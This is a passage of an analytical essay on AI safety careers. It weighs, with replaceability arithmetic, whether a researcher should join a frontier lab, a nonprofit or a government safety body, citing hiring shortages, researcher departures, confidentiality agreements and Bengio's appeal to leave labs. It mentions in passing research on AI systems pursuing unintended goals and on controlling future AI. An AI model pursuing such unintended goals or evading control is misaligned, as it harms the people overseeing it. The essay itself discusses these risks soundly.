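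Foundations have hired some grantmakers. Longview Philanthropy grew from four people to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team in the same period. The review's author guessed that faster growth might lower the quality of the work, but no foundation had said so. Advisers disagree about how much experience the job requires. 80,000 Hours suggests becoming an expert in a field first, whereas Hazell joined Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school. One grantmaker told the author that foundations often do better to hire committed young people and train them, because experienced people usually have more valuable work elsewhere. That is plausible, but this grantmaker had also started young.

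The review cites no figures on how many nonprofits have funded posts they can't fill, or how many have good candidates they can't pay. Most likely, established nonprofits doing the kind of work Coefficient Giving supports are mainly short of experienced people, while those it won't support are short of money. The engineer can ask what the nonprofit would do with her salary if she declined. If it would hire somebody else, she should ask how good that person is. If it would keep the money until the right person came along, the post is hard to fill.

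### Posts that only one person can hold

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argued in July 2026 that taking a unique executive post at a nonprofit or government safety body matters more than joining dozens of equally senior people at a lab. He knows this kind of work firsthand, but he also has an interest in attracting people to it.

Irving is probably right about some posts. A lab with 40 senior researchers can spread a missing colleague's duties among the other 39, but a nonprofit without a director has nobody to set its priorities or reassure its funders. A unique post like this has a large v, but whether r is also large depends on who else would take it, and some organisations have several excellent candidates to lead them. The value of a lab hire varies too. If the lab takes everyone who meets its standard, its forty-first senior researcher displaces nobody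 and may still do a great deal of useful work.

There is little evidence that safety organisations lack leaders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that they do, but relies mostly on anecdotes, including reports of a few organisations that had struggled for a long time to hire a leader. The shortage could be larger than it looks, because when a director leaves, a researcher may step in out of duty. This fills the vacancy but leaves the organisation with one fewer researcher and possibly a poor manager. People also have little reason to want the job, since leaders often get no more pay or status than technical researchers and carry more of the risk.

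The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker still. The author found no solid data showing one, and could only guess that at most a few dozen safety organisations start each year and that perhaps just a few turn out to be effective. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them.

Irving's argument doesn't apply to most junior posts. Many people could do a junior researcher's job at a nonprofit, and her absence rarely prevents anyone else from being useful. A small organisation may give her broader responsibility, but if it has only one senior researcher, she may get less guidance than at a lab. The argument applies better to a junior hire with an unusual combination of skills, such as an engineer who can test models and write a clear memo for a minister.

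### Who can work for a government

The top US government post in AI safety had no permanent holder in the summer of 2026. Chris Fall resigned in July as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A new director who stayed for years could have a large effect, but a short tenure limits what even an able director can do. A vacancy at the top also makes jobs lower down riskier, since a new director may change the priorities that attracted a recruit.

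The UK AI Security Institute probably employs far more people than METR or Apollo Research, so government bodies aren't necessarily small. Their more distinctive difficulty is that they can't hire everyone who is good enough. According to the review, some public posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy. Many governance jobs are also tied to one place, usually Washington for American policy and Brussels for European policy.

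Such rules make an eligible candidate harder to replace. Suppose four people in the world could do a certain job well and would accept it. If a citizenship rule excludes three of them, nobody else can do the job as well as the fourth, even though the field has plenty of talent. The excluded three can't help fill the post by turning down a lab, so a foreign engineer should compare the lab with the organisations that can hire her.

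The skills also take time to acquire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data suggesting a strong need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical understanding with knowledge of policy. Roughly 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance work, probably producing several hundred graduates a year in total. Most receive plenty of applications, yet at least a few leave places unfilled. But a fellowship can't quickly teach someone how a ministry makes decisions or how to win over politicians who disagree, and employers often want experience inside government.

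The review expressed the least certainty about this part. There was almost no public information on what governance organisations needed, and the fullest account dated from 2023. A candidate will learn more by asking a team how long its vacancies have been open, and whether the cause is a lack of suitable people, slow clearance or a budget limit.

### Where the experienced researchers have gone

Nonprofits compete with the labs for the same small group of experienced people, and insiders disagree about which employers have taken the most. METR has faced the complaint that about half its staff had been part of the AI safety community for years and would probably have done related work anyway. Someone at METR replied that very few of them had held full-time technical safety jobs before. METR had hired some straight from university or partway through a PhD, and the same person said they did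 not want to pull people away from other good work.

Both sides may have their facts right, because they are measuring different things. Hiring a PhD student takes nobody from an existing safety team, but that student might have joined one a year later. Estimating how much talent other organisations lost because METR grew would require knowing what each recruit would otherwise have done, and job histories are only partial evidence of that.

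Anthropic has clearly taken on more experienced technical researchers. One list, compiled from memory and probably with a couple of errors, includes 30 people there who had already done technical safety work before joining. Of these, 21 had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked full-time on safety in universities or nonprofits. If the list is representative, Anthropic drew its experienced safety researchers mainly from other labs. Losing the nine may still have hurt universities and nonprofits badly, since they had fewer senior people to begin with.

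Others object to counting technical researchers, because they think one more generalist, founder or good communicator would add more. If they are right, METR's recruits from policy and grantmaking matter more than a count of technical researchers suggests. The reported difficulty of hiring senior operations staff partly supports this view, but nobody in the debate had compared how long senior operations and technical research vacancies stay open.

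Joe Benton, who had worked on Anthropic's safety team, was one of two lab researchers who announced in September 2026 that they had left for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He thought that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, and that people could build the technical means to do so. But political will was missing, and so was legal cover for companies that might break antitrust law by agreeing to hold back together. He doubted that the will would appear "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". At METR he wanted to help change that and to show that independent checks are possible.

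The other was Josh Engels, who had enjoyed working on Google DeepMind's safety team and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). He said he moved because the stakes were so high. He planned to study how AI systems come to pursue unintended goals during training, whether existing safeguards are adequate, and whether the industry is on track to solve the problem.

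Both men cited the danger and what an independent organisation can do about it, so their moves are little evidence that METR was short of staff. If anything, Engels's choice suggests the opposite, because a nonprofit that can attract someone with offers from two labs may have other strong candidates too. A less well-known organisation might gain more from the same person. As with Scandinaro's move to OpenAI, the gain to the field also depends on how well their old teams can replace them.

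Universities are also losing people to the labs. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argue that as professors and students leave for the labs, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They call the concentration of knowledge inside the labs the "Silicon Tower". People there have models months ahead of the public ones, and the median researcher at OpenAI gets the equivalent of 3.1 days' work from AI agents for every day of human labour.

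The same facts could persuade an academic to leave, since a researcher without the newest models may fall further behind every year. Universities can also usually fill a vacant professorship, though perhaps with someone who knows less about advanced AI. The better argument for staying is that professors supervise students, and the field is shortest of experienced supervisors. This argument is most persuasive for someone whose research doesn't depend on unreleased models, such as a specialist in AI law or in AI's effects on employment, and whose students would struggle to find another supervisor.

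## What else changes with the employer: access, influence and harm

A lab can give an engineer who studies how AI systems behave the access to unreleased models that she often needs, though a specialist in AI law may never need it. The engineer may also gain some say in the company's decisions and learn how people build these systems. But she may speed up work that she thinks is dangerous and find it harder to say so. In the formula, better working conditions raise v, her output in the job, and the other effects belong in s.

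### Access to models, compute and colleagues

80,000 Hours expects lab staff to have stronger models, more compute, more information and better collaborators than they might have outside a lab. People who write a company's safety rules can also talk to those who must follow them. In the early 2010s, companies such as DeepMind attracted safety researchers by offering more resources and research time than universities could, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

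How much this access matters depends on the work. Protecting an unreleased model from theft has to happen inside the lab, as does most work on the company's own release rules. Researchers can study theory, law or public models almost anywhere. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, an older collection of views from 11 experts, thought more capable models would not help much with a lot of safety research, including theory and the study of models' inner workings. Outsiders can sometimes work inside a lab, as METR did when it spent three months at Anthropic, but the company sets the terms.

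Lab staff don't always get the resources they expect. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its compute to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the promised compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

Access also raises r, because the runner-up would have had the same models and compute. In the earlier invented example, the engineer produces 10 at the lab and the runner-up 9. Suppose access accounts for half of each figure, so outside the lab they would produce 5 and 4.5. If the lab had a 90% chance of filling the post without her and the runner-up now works outside, her joining adds 10 − 0.9 × (9 − 4.5) = 5.95. She would have added 5 in an outside post that would otherwise have stayed empty, so choosing the lab adds only 0.95 more, even though access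 doubles her own output. If the lab would have left its post empty, choosing it would add 5 more.

### Influence over the company's decisions

80,000 Hours advises against joining a lab mainly to change its culture, although influence can be a bonus. It also suggests spending almost all working time on the job itself, since criticism from a high performer is usually more powerful.

Events in 2026 suggest some staff have considerable influence. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), OpenAI employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Some researchers also publicly attacked a political group that favors the AI industry, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later called off a further $25 million donation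 to it.

It is unclear how much of this the staff caused. OpenAI said its policy positions followed from what it saw in its own technology, and executives were also responding to a political backlash. The leverage Curi describes belongs mostly to elite researchers, some of whom have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a new safety hire has much less of it. Curi also took OpenAI's firing of three employees that week as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent.

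In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research imagined a careless developer where only ten employees took seriously the risk of an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. He believed those ten could substantially reduce the danger if they were thoughtful. This argument favors joining labs with few such people. In a comment, Shlegeris said it did not apply to Anthropic, where many staff would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place. He added that Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that others could use.

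Some replies were skeptical. One objection was that almost every useful safety measure makes somebody else's work harder, so ten randomly chosen safety researchers would probably achieve little. The staff who could add the most may therefore have the fewest allies. A hire with political skill and a high tolerance for conflict might do well in that position, and she would probably differ more from the runner-up than she would at a company full of safety researchers. Someone who mainly wants to do quiet research would be a poor choice for the job.

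### Speeding up a dangerous race, or excusing it

80,000 Hours believes the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier labs, including those in marketing and human resources, speed up progress toward dangerous systems. Jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk are less likely to do so, but they can too. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, is widely regarded as a safety technique, but it arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful.

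The speed of AI progress matters if some safety problems take a long time to solve. One contributor to *Anonymous advice* imagined a problem that would take 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study, and 10 years with it. If disaster would follow five years after such AI arrived, researchers could do only half the work in that time, so they would need to start 10 years before it arrived. However, 80,000 Hours mentions that if companies hold back now while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, later progress could be faster and leave less time to adapt.

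Some writers on the EA Forum conclude that nobody worried about AI should work at a frontier lab, even on safety. They argue that a lab uses the safety research that helps its products and neglects the rest, and that it can point to its safety team when it recruits idealistic engineers or argues against stricter rules. Because the labs put far more effort into making models powerful than into making them safe, they also doubt that one more safety researcher would noticeably improve the odds of a good outcome.

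It is hard to claim both that lab safety work is harmful and that one more researcher changes little, because if she has little effect, she also adds little to the race. The objection holds only if her harmful effects are large and her useful ones small, which is why the point about selective use matters most. This imbalance is plausible for research that makes a model more obedient and so easier to sell, but much less plausible for preventing the theft of a model or gathering evidence that one is dangerous.

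In a Forum discussion of these jobs, one commenter asked whether it would be better if nobody at the labs worked on safety. Another argued that even safety staff with little power can keep track of what the company is doing and leave a record of internal warnings. Researchers who build the models may take the risks more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried. And if the company's politics change, people who have thought about the problem will already be there. The critic replied that staff who don't resist now may never do so. The arguments for safety staff make a good case for having some at every lab, but a weaker case for adding another at a lab that already has a hundred or more.

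The amount of harm also depends on whether the lab would have filled the post anyway. Suppose the critics are right, so that the engineer's 10 units of useful work become 5 units of net harm and the runner-up's 9 become 4.5. If the post would have stayed empty, her joining does the full 5 units of harm. If the lab had a 90% chance of filling it without her, and the runner-up now leaves the field, her joining does only 0.95 units of net harm (−5 − 0.9 × (−4.5) = −0.95). The critics' objection therefore matters most when the lab is short of talent, though the smaller figure still doesn't justify doing harmful work.

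### Pay, confidentiality and changing one's mind

Lab pay can make it hard to leave. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill wrote that a technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year at some employers, including equity. Equity also gives staff a financial reason to oppose anything that would hurt the company commercially. 80,000 Hours warns that pay packages often reward people for staying, and that some stay longer than they think they should.

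Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it or reveal that the agreements existed. Anthropic once had secret agreements of this kind, according to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who moved there from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. He adds in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the company has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

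Some staff now speak very freely, but nobody can count the employees who decided to keep quiet. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

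Carlsmith settled the terms for his public writing before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps its communications staff informally updated. If these arrangements stop him from writing as he wants to, he will see that as a strong reason to leave. A junior applicant has less bargaining power, but can still ask what she may publish and whether she may talk to outside evaluators.

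A gradual change of mind is harder to guard against. One contributor to *Anonymous advice* said that people at labs tended to have or develop the view that making AI safe would be fairly easy, and attributed this partly to motivated reasoning and social conformity. The labs also attract people who already believe in the labs' work, so an outsider can't easily tell how many changed their minds after joining. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company and being financially ready to quit.

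Motivated reasoning doesn't require high pay, though. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor whose research helped make modern AI possible, admits that he long played down warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He describes this in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

A nonprofit job doesn't guarantee independence either. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the whole effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Lab employees who have become rich also donate to organisations that scrutinize the labs. A nonprofit researcher who owns no equity in a lab may therefore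 still depend on people who do.

### Experience for later work

80,000 Hours thinks working at a lab is one of the best ways to gain experience for a career in AI safety, especially for people early in their careers. Their direct impact is likely to be small at first, and they have decades to use what they learn. One contributor to *Anonymous advice* was most enthusiastic about researchers who spend some time at a lab and some time outside, because each gives them a different perspective.

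Critics on the EA Forum reply that labs are poor places to train. They argue that anyone good enough for a lab to hire as a researcher can probably do good research elsewhere, and that labs have high turnover and few opportunities for direct mentoring. Even if they are right about research skills, people can learn things at a lab that are hard to learn outside, such as how a company decides whether a model is ready for release. Benton and Engels took that kind of knowledge with them when they moved to METR.

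The runner-up would also have gained experience at the lab, so only the difference in how the two would use it counts. That difference could be large if the engineer is much more likely to take her knowledge to a government or nonprofit. But high pay may keep her at the lab, and outside evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they assess.

### Three positions on joining

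80,000 Hours believes a lab job is the best option for some people and would be extremely harmful for others. It distinguishes jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk from most other jobs, which it advises people to avoid unless they feel very confident that the company is a force for good. The advice dates from June 2023, and in September 2026 the page still gave August 2024 as its last substantial update, so its comparisons between companies are too old to rely on. The distinction between jobs is less dated, because preventing the theft of a dangerous model is useful whoever runs the company.

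Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He did so even though he thought this technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. He also took seriously the concern that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's safety talent, which could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticize the company, and keep researchers from employers where they would be more useful. He joined mainly because the job suited his background and he thought he could do this work notably better at Anthropic than elsewhere. He also expected to learn a lot about how labs work.

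One commenter thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not joining Anthropic, and that he could do more by campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight. His reasoning is most persuasive for someone unusually well matched to a particular role, where v is well above r. It gives less support to an engineer who would be one of many similar researchers. Carlsmith chose not to explain in detail how he had compared Anthropic with his other options, although he considered this comparison a major source of uncertainty.

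In October 2026, Bengio appealed to lab employees to leave if they truly prioritized safety. He granted that they had far more information and resources than the public, and said he was not judging those who stayed, but he argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough. He also said that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, lacked "time, and people like you". LawZero has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Like Shah and Irving, Bengio is recruiting, so his description of the need deserves some caution.

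The appeal is strongest for people who make models more powerful, because moving to LawZero would take them out of the race and into safety research. A member of a lab's safety team already does safety research, so the gain from her move depends on how well the lab could replace her and how well LawZero could fill its post without her. Coxon's resignation is weak evidence about safety jobs because, according to his statement in Revkin (2026), *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

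### The next hire and the existence of the company

Bengio and Carlsmith disagree partly about whether companies like Anthropic should be building frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported from an interview with Bengio that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. Bengio rejects the claim that each company must get there first because only it can be trusted. Carlsmith thinks a wiser, better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. As things are, he tentatively considers Anthropic a net benefit, because it can, for example, share evidence of danger and promote better industry practices. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he acknowledges that the company's staff would have been doing something else.

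Those arguments do not settle whether the engineer should join. Carlsmith says that Anthropic's overall effect is not "a decisive crux" for him, because a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation. Someone who is glad that Anthropic exists may also think its next safety recruit would do more good at a government body. Three considerations are about the next hire: the worry about concentrated talent, whether the engineer needs unreleased models, and whether she would use her influence differently from the runner-up. The claim that safety work helps a lab race ahead matters both for judging the company and for the engineer's choice, but to choose she needs to know what her own research would add.

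Bengio's appeal also raises the question of what would happen if many people acted together. A lab can probably replace one safety researcher who resigns, but if half the team resigned at once, it would soon run out of comparable candidates, and executives would be under much more pressure to respond. That could slow the company down, or leave it moving just as fast with fewer people checking its models. An engineer deciding alone shouldn't credit herself with the effects of a mass departure unless her choice is likely to influence others.
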